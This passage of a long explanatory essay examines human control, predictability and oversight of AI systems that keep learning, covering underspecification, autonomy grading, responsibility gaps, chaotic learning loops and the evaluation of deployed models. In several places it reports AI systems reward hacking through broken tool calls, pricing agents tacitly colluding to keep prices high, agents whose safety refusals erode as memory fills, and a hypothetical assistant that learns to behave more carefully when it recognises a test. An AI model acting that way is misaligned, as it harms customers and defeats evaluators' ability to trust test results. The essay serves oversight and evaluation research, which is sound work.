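His main worry was timing. A driver who sees the wall too late to brake can't use the brakes to any effect, and people may likewise understand what a fast machine is doing only after it has finished. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. In symbols, intervention works only if

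$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where the last term is the time until the harm can't be undone. Being able to switch a machine off shortens only the time to act. Cursor's engineers can stop Composer's updates whenever they like, but if a kind of bug takes three weeks to surface, about 100 newer versions will have gone live by then. Wiener compared this situation to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the nerves don't report where the limbs are, so the patient falls over.

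Samuel replied in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer, in which he argues that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules.

Much of this reply misses Wiener's point, because the bottle factory ruins its owner without having a will. But Wiener invited the reply by comparing machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters.

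Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. That was reasonable for computers that stored and processed information, which Samuel named as their principal use. But few computers in 1981 learned from the results of their own actions, so the absence of disasters was weak evidence about machines that do.

Samuel's position was stronger for checkers itself. He wanted a program that won, and he got one. He couldn't have chosen its moves, because they were better than his, but he had no reason to prefer one winning move to another. Setting the goal is enough to direct the outcome when people don't care about anything the goal leaves open. That was true in checkers, where the goal left open only the moves, but a goal such as "more listening time" also leaves open what happens to the listeners.

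### Several models can meet the same goal

A learning system's update procedure works only towards its objective, but the model it produces does not always do so. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, a program often kept cooperating in a game where a selfish move always earned a higher reward. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread to answers that the reward for playfulness never scored.

That people set the objective is mostly true, but they may be a crowd, like the users whose sorting trains Stalwart's spam filter.

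Even if both claims were entirely true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, as the shop's delivery forecast shows. The forecast is u days for the city and u + v days for the islands. If all the training orders went to the islands and took six days, the loss is (u + v − 6)². Gradient descent then always changes u and v by the same amount, so the difference between them stays what it was at the start.

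| Starting values (u, v) | Final values | Island forecast | City forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 6 days | 3 days |
| 2, 0 | 4, 2 | 6 days | 4 days |
| 4, 0 | 5, 1 | 6 days | 5 days |

All three models have zero loss, and no test on island orders can distinguish them. Their city forecasts differ by up to two days because they started from different values, which nobody chose with the city in mind.

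In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that score about equally well on new examples of the kind it trained on. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same code and objective. The copies differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, which differed only in the random choices of their final training stage. They tested all the copies on ordinary photographs, heavily distorted photographs, and photographs of objects in unusual settings.

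| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the copies' scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNets would typically be half a point apart on ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on pixelated ones. The test has 50,000 images, so random errors on individual images could produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points in a copy's score. Picking the copy with the best ordinary score wouldn't have helped, because ordinary scores were only weakly correlated with scores on distorted images, and every 95% interval for the correlation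 included zero.

The larger model was more accurate than ResNet on every test, but its copies didn't always agree more closely than ResNet's. Their spread was smaller on pixelated images and larger on images with altered contrast.

Models with equal scores can behave differently even in familiar conditions. On average, two ResNet copies disagreed on 16.0% of the ordinary photographs and 50.9% of those in the unusual settings.

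D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), though it rests on only 287 images from that camera. The evidence was weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied between copies by more than chance would suggest for one skin type (p = 0.03), but they tested several types, so one such result isn't surprising.

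Samuel could answer that people put the random seed in as well. The same code, run with the same seed on the same machine, can produce exactly the same model. So "nothing comes out which has not been put in" still holds as a statement about causes. But someone who shuffles a deck of cards causes their order without directing it. Directing an outcome means choosing the inputs with some idea of what they will lead to, and nobody chooses a seed with an idea of how the resulting model will handle pixelated photographs.

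Reward hacking is a different failure. Composer's training made broken tool calls a way to avoid penalties, so a second run with another seed would probably have produced the same behaviour. The objective did direct the outcome in that case, but towards something its designers didn't want. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure *structural*, because every model trained the same way tends to share it. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around spots they suspect, and using those marks would have helped any model trained on the same pictures to classify them accurately.

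The remedies also differ. A structural failure requires a different objective or different data, while underspecification requires people to add whatever the objective left open. In the shop, a single city order would be enough to add it. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour that matters in use, and their results suggest that adding such requirements need not lower the ordinary score. However, it is difficult to think of the requirement before the first city order arrives.

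All these models had finished training. In a learning loop, small differences between copies could grow, because each copy influences the data it learns from next. In Ensign and colleagues' urn model, early chance differences in where patrols were sent grew in this way. Two recommenders that differed only in their random seeds might likewise end up with different audiences, though D'Amour and colleagues didn't test this.

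### Four ways of being in charge

Choosing the goal is only one form of control. Others are approving each change, being able to intervene, and understanding the result. Having one form doesn't guarantee any of the others.

Approval is the rarest form of human direction, at least for individual parameters, because nobody could usefully review each small adjustment to a large model. It is more practical to approve whole versions, as Cursor does with Composer, but passing the tests doesn't show how a new version differs from the old one in situations the tests don't cover. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, people still steer or contribute to most code changes.

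OpenAI could have removed the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins at any time, but for months it didn't know the reward was the cause. This was a small, harmless example of the problem Wiener described with his bottle factory.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a framework for separating these powers. The AI system works in a *task layer* inside an *oversight layer*. Overseers receive information from the task through monitoring and send their decisions back through intervention. Wiener's patient with ataxia can intervene but not monitor, while a passenger who watches the wall approach from the back seat can monitor but not intervene. The framework places staff, managers, organisations, regulators and governments in the wider system, so several people may each hold one part of "human control".

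### Grading autonomy

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system as one that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. Many governments have adopted this definition. It therefore allows for people to supply the objective while the system works out how to meet it. It also lists autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment as separate properties that vary between systems.

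Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, convert this definition into a grading scheme. Older schemes put a system on a single ladder, such as the levels of self-driving. INSYTE grades it from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions, four of which bear directly on human direction:

- **Underspecification** is how little of the system's behaviour engineers wrote down as rules. (D'Amour and colleagues use the word differently, for a training procedure that could return many equally good models.)
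- **Adaptiveness** is how well the system copes with uncertainty and change in use.
- **Independence from intervention** is how rarely an operator has to step in.
- **Independence from oversight** is how rarely anyone has to check.

Porter and colleagues apply the scheme to three driving components. Emergency braking gets 1 for underspecification and 2 for adaptiveness, because its decisions mostly follow written rules. Highway overtaking gets 3 and 4. A component for complex intersections gets 3 and 5, partly because it can improve through learning while in use.

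Porter and colleagues' level descriptions also fit other kinds of systems. Assigning a system to a level takes some judgement, and when two levels seem to fit equally well, the researchers suggest choosing the higher one to avoid understating the risk.

| | Underspecification | Adaptiveness | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | 0: all rules written | 1: one kind of change, fixed response | 5: none needed | 5: checked only after a fault |
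| Stalwart's spam filter | 3: learned from labelled mail | 2: known kinds of change, preset responses | 4: occasional corrections | 4: users look through the Junk folder now and then |
| Composer | 4: learned largely from unlabelled text, then from use | 5: unfamiliar code, and updates from experience | 2: works best with some guidance | 3: the user assesses each finished task |

Porter and colleagues describe two kinds of freedom a system can have, one from the instructions an engineer gives before use and the other from those an operator gives during use. The thermostat has only the second, because it runs for years with nobody watching but its makers wrote every response. Composer has more of the first, because people supervise it much more closely but nobody wrote most of its behaviour. Arguing that people direct a system because someone is supervising it confuses the two kinds.

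The scheme does not reliably distinguish systems that keep learning from those that don't. The spam filter and the emergency brake both score 2 for adaptiveness, though only the filter may treat an identical input differently next month because of what it has learned since. The adaptiveness scale measures how many kinds of change a system can handle, and learning is an explicit criterion only at the top level. A developer who wants to know whether last month's inspection still applies would need a separate grade for whether the system's parameters change in use.

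### Who answers for what nobody chose?

If people don't direct everything a learning system does, it may be unfair to hold them responsible for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about what it will do and have enough control over it. A machine that keeps learning while in use acts on rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote or can predict, so nobody meets these conditions for some of its actions. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

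The argument is weak because it requires too much knowledge. A dog owner can't predict which visitor the dog will bite, but knows that dogs bite. Similarly, the developer of the eye-disease model couldn't have known which copy would do badly on a new camera. But since D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, any developer can know that copies with equal scores may perform differently on a new camera, and can test them on the cameras that clinics use. Developers can therefore foresee that a model may behave unpredictably in untested conditions, and releasing it anyway is a human decision.

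Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), replied that no technology creates a responsibility gap by itself. Whether anyone answers for a learning machine depends on the arrangements people make, and they can refuse arrangements that leave nobody accountable. A company that updates its model every five hours has decided how much to understand before each release. Because it could have chosen a slower cycle, it can't reasonably cite its speed as the reason it wasn't in control.

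A further argument for holding a company liable is financial and doesn't depend on fault. Suppose that faster updates earn a company €10,000 more a week but cost its users €15,000 in broken software. If the users bear that loss, the company gains by speeding up, even though it and its users together are €5,000 worse off. Making the company pay gives it a reason to slow down. Whoever releases the loop and profits from it is usually also best placed to test, monitor and stop it. The law already imposes liability without fault for some products, following the same reasoning.

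These replies close most of the gap, but a company can owe a victim compensation without anyone having done wrong. It may have tested everything a careful developer would have and still cause a serious injury. John Danaher wrote in 2016 of a "retribution gap", in which people want someone to punish and nobody deserves it. Matthias's argument still applies to such cases, but they should be rarer than he feared, because injuries that no careful developer could have foreseen are much less common than injuries that nobody specifically predicted.

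The argument from profit is also weaker when nobody is selling anything. Suppose a university's spam filter sends a job offer to the Junk folder because other staff had flagged similar messages. The staff sorted their own mail honestly, and the university makes no money from the filter. But the university chose to run the filter and could have warned people to check their Junk folders, so it still makes the most sense to hold it responsible for the mistake.

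The wrong person can also be held responsible. Porter and colleagues asked sixteen researchers and practitioners to try out INSYTE. One of them, a medic, warned that clinicians may be expected to safeguard a machine they don't understand and have little part in running, yet be liable for what it does. Porter and colleagues call this a *liability sink*, and think their scheme could expose it by showing that a system is inherently hard to supervise. The evaluators had mixed views on how useful the scheme would be for settling liability, and none of them was a lawyer. But a hospital that wants a doctor to answer for a system's advice has to give that doctor the time to check it, the information to judge it and the authority to overrule it. Otherwise the hospital should answer for the advice itself.

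## Predictability: what can be forecast about a system that keeps learning

Whether a careful developer could have foreseen an injury depends partly on what kind of forecast was possible. A developer might try to forecast the score a learning loop will reach on its objective, the behaviour that will earn that score, the state the loop will settle in, and the loop's effects on people. The forecast of the score can be excellent even when the other three are poor.

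Scores often follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues' formula for the score reached by picking the best of many answers made correct predictions well beyond the range they had fitted it to. But it doesn't predict what the answers will look like.

Models with almost the same score can behave differently. For example, D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy differed more on pixelated ones.

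In the urn model of policing, it is hard to predict how patrols will end up divided between the two areas, because chance events early on determine the split. The total number of recorded crimes is easier to predict. If officers find a crime on 10% of visits in either area, 10,000 visits will produce about 1,000 recorded crimes, give or take 60.

The system's effects on people may be missing from its records or appear only as a tiny change in an average. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, an accurate forecast of the average rating could still have missed the chatbot's harmful advice to a few susceptible users.

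Some loops, such as Hardt's model of retraining on watch time, are simple enough to forecast in full if nothing else changes. In others, even someone who knows the exact update rule can forecast wrongly, for either of two reasons.

### Small differences that grow

The standard example is the *logistic map*, a rule for repeatedly updating a number x between 0 and 1:

$$x_{\text{next}} = r\,x\,(1 - x)$$

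With r = 2, starting values of 0.3 and 0.3001 both lead to 0.5, and after three steps they are only about a millionth apart. With r = 4, the same two starting values lead to completely different values.

| Step | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.3001 | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0860 | 0.0020 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.0278 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.4077 |
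| 13 | 0.9883 | 0.5002 | 0.4881 |
| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 | 0.9536 |

Each step multiplies a small gap by the slope of the rule, 4 − 8x, ignoring the sign. That factor is 4 at the ends of the range and 0 in the middle, so some steps widen the gap and others narrow it. Over a long run the typical factor is 2, so a gap of 0.0001 grows to roughly 0.0001 × 2^n after n steps. It reaches 1, the full range, after about 13 steps, when 2^n is about 10,000. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely delays this by only about ten steps, because 2^10 is about 1,000.

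A rule that keeps amplifying small differences in this way is *chaotic*, and the average logarithm of the amplification factor, here ln 2, is its *Lyapunov exponent*. Some properties of a chaotic system are still predictable. From almost any starting value, the logistic map with r = 4 spends about 20% of its steps below 0.1, so its long-run averages are predictable even though its value at step 50 is not. A score is usually an average over many cases, which is one reason it can be predictable even when the system's behaviour is not.

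Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research that found chaos in very simple reinforcement learners coupled to their environment. They argue by analogy that systems built on language models could also be chaotic, because these systems combine words, manage memories and update parameters through complicated nonlinear operations, which can produce chaos. Randomness in the system wouldn't remove the problem, since random systems can amplify small differences too.

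Experiments have shown that arbitrary choices affect how neural networks turn out. The random seed mattered for D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers, and the order of training mattered in *ContinualDrive*. But these experiments compared finished models. Demonstrating chaos would require starting two runs almost identically and observing the gap between them grow exponentially. One such pair would show that a system is chaotic somewhere, but finding only pairs that stay close would not rule out chaos elsewhere.

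### Several places to settle

A loop can also be hard to forecast because it has more than one possible end state. Suppose a video feed has only cooking and gaming videos, and each round of retraining squares the ratio of cooking to gaming. If cooking starts at 45% of the feed, its share falls to 40%, 31%, 17%, 4% and then 0.2%. If it starts at 55%, gaming shrinks in the same way and cooking takes over.

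Cooking disappears from the feed if its starting share is 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, but a start at 51% ends with a feed full of cooking. A tester who tried only the first four would think the system very predictable and have no evidence of the other outcome. The set of starting points that lead to one end state is its *basin of attraction*, and tests inside one basin don't show what happens in the others.

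This is a separate problem from chaos, because in the feed example anyone who knows that the starting share is below 50% can forecast the end state with certainty. By contrast, in the logistic map with r = 4, which is chaotic, almost every start leads to the same long-run pattern, but nobody can forecast where in that pattern x will be.

Random testing helps if the tests resemble real use. If 1% of real starting points lead to a bad end state, 100 random tests will miss all of them 37% of the time, and it takes 299 tests to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. If the share is one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 tests for the same chance. These figures don't apply when an attacker chooses the starting point.

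Pacchiardi and colleagues again argue from analogy that systems based on language models may have several end states. Old entries in a memory can reinforce themselves, and the loss of a large network has many separate low points where training could settle. Users can strengthen the effect by rewarding the habits a system already has. Simulated markets provide more direct evidence, since researchers can run the same learning programs thousands of times and see where they end up.

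### Programs that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two programs each sell one of two similar products. Every period, they simultaneously set their prices, each choosing from 15 options. Each product costs 1 to make. If both sellers maximised their profit for a single period, taking the other's price as given, they would charge about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

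Each program uses Q-learning, the method that kept cooperating in Krueger and colleagues' experiment. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each situation s and each price a, a table holds an estimate Q(s, a) of the profit that will follow, 3,375 estimates in all. After every period the program updates one of them:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

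Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the estimate for the best price in that situation. The step size α is 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so profit one period later counts 5% less.

In each period, the program picks either the price with the highest estimate or a random price. The share of random picks starts at 100% and falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. A session ends when neither program's preferred prices have changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. The programs can't communicate, and nobody tells them anything about the market or asks them to cooperate.

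Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the *profit gain*:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

where π is now the average profit per seller once the prices have settled, π_N is the profit under competition and π_M the profit each seller would make under monopoly pricing. In this market π_N works out at 0.223 per potential customer and π_M at 0.337, so a profit of 0.32 is a gain of 85%. Across a wide range of settings for step size and exploration, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment it was 85%.

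| How the session ended | Share of sessions | Average profit gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charged the same constant price | 27.7% | 87% |
| Each charged a different constant price | 36.6% | 86% |
| Prices alternated in a cycle of two periods | 23.8% | 85% |
| Prices followed a longer cycle | 11.9% | 79% |

The score was fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of 11 points between sessions, but the prices were not, even though all the sessions used identical programs in an identical market. Calvano and colleagues conclude that how a pair coordinates depends on the specific history of its interactions. Even so, customers almost always paid more than they would have under competition, so that effect could be safely forecast.

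### Was it punishment?

Undercutting the other program is usually unprofitable because the other program retaliates. If both charge 1.78, each earns 0.323. A program that cut its price to about 1.60 would raise its own profit to 0.355 for one period. Calvano and colleagues forced one program to make such a cut, then let both carry on with what they had learned. In the next period the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 on average, and the two then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. In over 95% of cases, the program that made the cut lost more profit afterwards than it had gained.

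Economists call this punishment, and many reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that punishment sustains. Calvano and colleagues found evidence that the programs' high prices were collusion in this sense. The profit gain fell to 16% when the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, which makes the threat of lower future profits matter less. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices and so couldn't react to a cut.

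Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs and got the same high prices and the same response to a cut. They then froze the programs and ran further tests, which point to a different explanation:

- When they forced one program to *raise* its price, the other usually dropped its own just as it did after a cut. A rule meant to protect high prices has no need to do this.
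- They paired each program with a scripted seller that kept its price high until someone undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it and lost the high prices for good.
- For each program, they calculated the best possible plan against its frozen partner. On average it earned 17.5% more than the program did. A single cut followed by a return to the old prices doesn't pay, but a longer plan does, and the programs had never tried one.

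In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the frozen programs returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 starting situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the return after a price cut is just what such a system does after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They noted that after a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering, and thought a system drifting back to rest wouldn't do that. Their argument is weak for a table of 225 separate situations, because nothing forces the prices to return directly.

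Prices are high, but the newer tests make it doubtful that punishment keeps them high, at least for these simple programs. A regulator who looked only for punishment could therefore miss the high prices, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also warns.

A new training run with another random seed can settle at different prices, so testing one frozen pair from all 225 starts isn't enough to find every end state. That test would usually find only one, and the tester might conclude that the system has no others.

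Changing the partner has an even larger effect. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen programs from different training runs, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly. Calvano and colleagues had re-matched programs that kept learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. A test of a pricing program with one partner is therefore a poor forecast of what the program will do with another, at least at first.

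### From the simulation to the petrol station

With the middle settings for step size and exploration, Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is 97 years for a seller that changes its price every hour. Profits start rising much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first, though the re-matching results suggest that much of this training wouldn't carry over to real competitors.

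Programs that learn faster can reach high prices sooner. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used neural networks that can set any price within a range. Each update also changes the estimates for similar prices, so the program doesn't have to try every combination separately. These programs could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price an hour. In 36% of simulations, a one-period price cut wouldn't have been profitable for either seller. This kind of test, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider too weak, doesn't show that a longer plan would also be unprofitable.

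It is also unclear how closely such simulations resemble real pricing software. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing, and that the high prices disappear with enough exploration. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the same amount of training, prices fell from 0.64 to 0.23 on their scale when the programs could choose among 200 prices instead of 15. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices, but they measured profit instead of price and trained the programs until their behaviour settled.

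The learning rule matters too. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning rules in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. One of the rules, the upper confidence bound, gives a bonus to options it knows little about. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without this rule had reached competitive prices. When both sellers used it, prices stayed close to the highest allowed.

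People can also interfere. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports only limited evidence that a pricing algorithm promoted collusion in an experiment where participants chose whether to use it. Some participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it.

The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. In markets with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all the stations adopted it. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in an article of the same title that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. In small markets where every station adopted the software, margins rose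 by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. The software's developers say a large majority of customers let it set prices without human intervention.

Softer competition explains this pattern better than improved demand forecasts do, because better forecasts should help a station whether or not its rivals have the software. The timing also fits a learning process, since in a 2021 draft of the study by Assad and colleagues, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. But a year has only 8,760 hours, about 1% of the 850,000 periods in the simulation, so the stations' software was probably not learning from scratch as Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

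No station announced that it had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in pricing, such as more frequent changes and faster reactions to rivals. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If so, a shared supplier could have coordinated prices without either station's program learning to do so.

### Language models as sellers

Sellers can also ask a language model to set prices. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues found that such agents quickly reached high prices without communicating or being told to coordinate. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that wording had a similar effect with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, though prices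 stayed further below the monopoly level.

These agents adapt through the text they read, and what it contains can determine the outcome. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using language models in the market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. When two agents received the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period, they kept prices high. When two agents instead received a summary of past results and, every 25 periods, chose how often to charge each price, they moved towards competitive prices.

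Some mixed pairs didn't settle on a price. One agent would set a high price, the other would learn to charge just below it, and the first would occasionally cut its price to win back customers before raising it again. Bichler and colleagues point out that economic theory describes which outcomes repeated competition can sustain, but doesn't predict which one a particular pair of learners will reach.

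The effects of remedies are also hard to forecast. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), instructing the agents to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. In Garra's experiment, a warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level, while expected fines or a new competitor worked better. The two experiments used different models and markets, so neither result is a reliable guide to how a remedy would work with other models or in other markets.

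### Testing where a system is heading

Tests before release usually measure a system at one moment. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that if a system will keep learning, evaluators should study its *trajectory*, which is how its behaviour changes as it learns from successive experiences. For instance, a medical assistant that learns from empathetic conversations could gradually get worse at reasoning about patients' privacy, even though it passed every test at release. Someone could also deliberately steer a system with a series of requests that each look harmless.

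Their proposal has two main parts. In a *sandbox*, many copies of the system learn from long series of interactions under controlled conditions. The interactions can come from a script, from simulated users who react to the system, or from the system's own choices about what to try next. At regular intervals, evaluators pause the learning and test what each copy can do and what it tends to do.

The sandbox records then become training data for a *predictive monitor*, which forecasts the results of later tests from the system's current state and upcoming interactions. The forecasts should be *calibrated*, so that when the monitor gives a 10% chance that a system will start to comply with harmful requests, this happens about one time in ten. The monitor should also warn when a system is becoming harder to predict.

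Chaos would limit how far ahead the plan's monitor can forecast. If there are several end states, the system may never reach the one that matters while it is in the sandbox.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* is a position paper and reports no trial of the whole scheme. It cites earlier work by Bigelow and colleagues, who used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context. The pricing experiments also come close to a sandbox test, since they let programs learn, then froze and tested them. They show that the results depend heavily on who else is in the sandbox. Reproducing the other participants will be even harder when they are people.

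### Updates that shrink differences

Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast. One option is a *contractive* update rule, which brings any two versions of a system closer together when they receive the same data. If each update multiplies the gap between them by 0.9, less than 1% of the gap remains after 44 updates. When the data come from a fixed source, such a rule avoids both obstacles, because small differences fade and every starting point leads to the same end state.

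But the users also have to be part of the calculation. Take the rule that moves a prediction w halfway towards the latest observation y. Two copies that start apart and see the same observations halve their gap with every update, so in a sandbox that replays recorded data, the rule looks perfectly safe. Now suppose that y is watch time and that each extra predicted minute causes 1.2 minutes of extra viewing. The copies then see different observations, and each update multiplies their gap by

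$$1 - 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.2 = 1.1$$

After 24 updates, the gap is about ten times its initial size. This growth would show up only in a sandbox whose simulated users react to the predictions.

Contraction also has a drawback, because a system that quickly loses the traces of its past loses what it learned from them. An end state that is easy to forecast can still be bad. A system rewarded for curiosity visits more of the states it could reach, which helps evaluators find them, but it may be more sensitive to small differences. A system that avoids surprises is steadier but may get stuck. Developers could also cap how much a system learns before someone checks it, or have the monitor pause or undo learning when its forecasts become unreliable.

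### Is all this necessary, and could it work?

Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss the objection that no general-purpose system that keeps learning can avoid chaos and multiple end states. They accept that this may be true, but think only experiments can settle it. The pricing results give some reason to hope that developers can forecast what matters most, because the profit gain and the direction of the effect on customers were predictable even though the exact prices weren't.

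Existing filters on a system's output will still catch obviously harmful text, but Pacchiardi and colleagues expect them to miss newly learned behaviour or to catch it too late. Developers also retrain models in deliberately harmful ways before release to find out what they could become. This has much the same aim as a sandbox, but it doesn't use information about what a particular system encounters after release.

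The simplest alternative is to run a full set of tests after every update, as researchers do with narrow learning systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this is infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. A million users with one update each per day would require a million rounds of testing a day. This objection is much weaker when all users share one model. Cursor needs only one round of tests for each new version of Composer, or about five a day, and already runs these tests.

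## Oversight: checking a system that changes between inspections

Composer does not change between releases, so Cursor can test each version. If a coding assistant instead updated its parameters after each conversation, the assistant that customers used in June would differ from the one that inspectors had tested in January.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary assistant of this kind, CodeBot, to argue that safety evaluations expire:

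1. A test describes the version that people tested.
2. The system keeps changing after the test.
3. So the result stops describing what users meet.

CodeBot passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, most of them with good reason, so it learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more carefully during them. All of this can happen without an attacker. A model's safety training is stored in the same parameters as its other skills, so ordinary learning can overwrite it.

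### Does a test result really expire?

The second premise is true of CodeBot but not of Composer, because Cursor tests each checkpoint before releasing it. This works only for quick tests, though. If outside experts needed weeks to test a version for dangerous knowledge, newer versions would have replaced it long before the experts finished.

The argument is strongest for systems that learn separately for each user, since nobody can run a full set of tests on every copy. The Initiative applies the argument only to systems whose parameters change, and wrote in January 2026 that the leading models did not yet learn this way at scale. Notes in a system's memory can by themselves change how safely it behaves, but the Initiative excludes memory because the parameters stay the same and people can delete a harmful document.

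Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent that writes down strategies from past tasks and reads them before new ones. Its language model did not change during the test. Without notes, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of notes on ordinary programming problems, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated household, where agents that remembered only harmless tasks soon became easier to misuse and none returned to its original level of safety. Safety results for a new agent with an empty memory can therefore also become outdated as its memory fills, even if the model stays the same.

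The conclusion is a little too strong, because a system can change without changing in the respect that people tested. An update that teaches CodeBot a new programming library may leave its refusals alone. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, has a simple measure of how much an update changed:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If two versions choose differently on 12 of 1,000 saved requests, D is 1.2%, and engineers can review those 12. Some of the changes may be improvements. D doesn't measure changes in what an answer says, so it could stay at zero even if a chatbot began agreeing with everyone.

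### Limits on what may change

The Initiative proposes a *drift bound*, which requires a deployed model to stay within some distance of the version that people evaluated and triggers a new evaluation if it strays further. The comparison has to be with the evaluated version, not the previous one, because small updates can add up to a large change.

Engineers can also build a limit into the update rule. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is losing certification, because test reports and security reviews all refer to one specific file of numbers. It presents a way for a model to keep learning without changing the released file, with a proof that training can't leave the permitted set of parameter values. Such a proof rules out some changes without the need to test for them. But updates are useful only if they change some of the model's answers,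 and the old reports don't cover the new answers.

Another option is to let only one part of a system learn and keep the part responsible for safety fixed. This protects the fixed part from being overwritten, but the combined system can still behave very differently. In *ContinualDrive*, for example, training only the small adapters damaged one driving model more than retraining all of it did.

### Release gates

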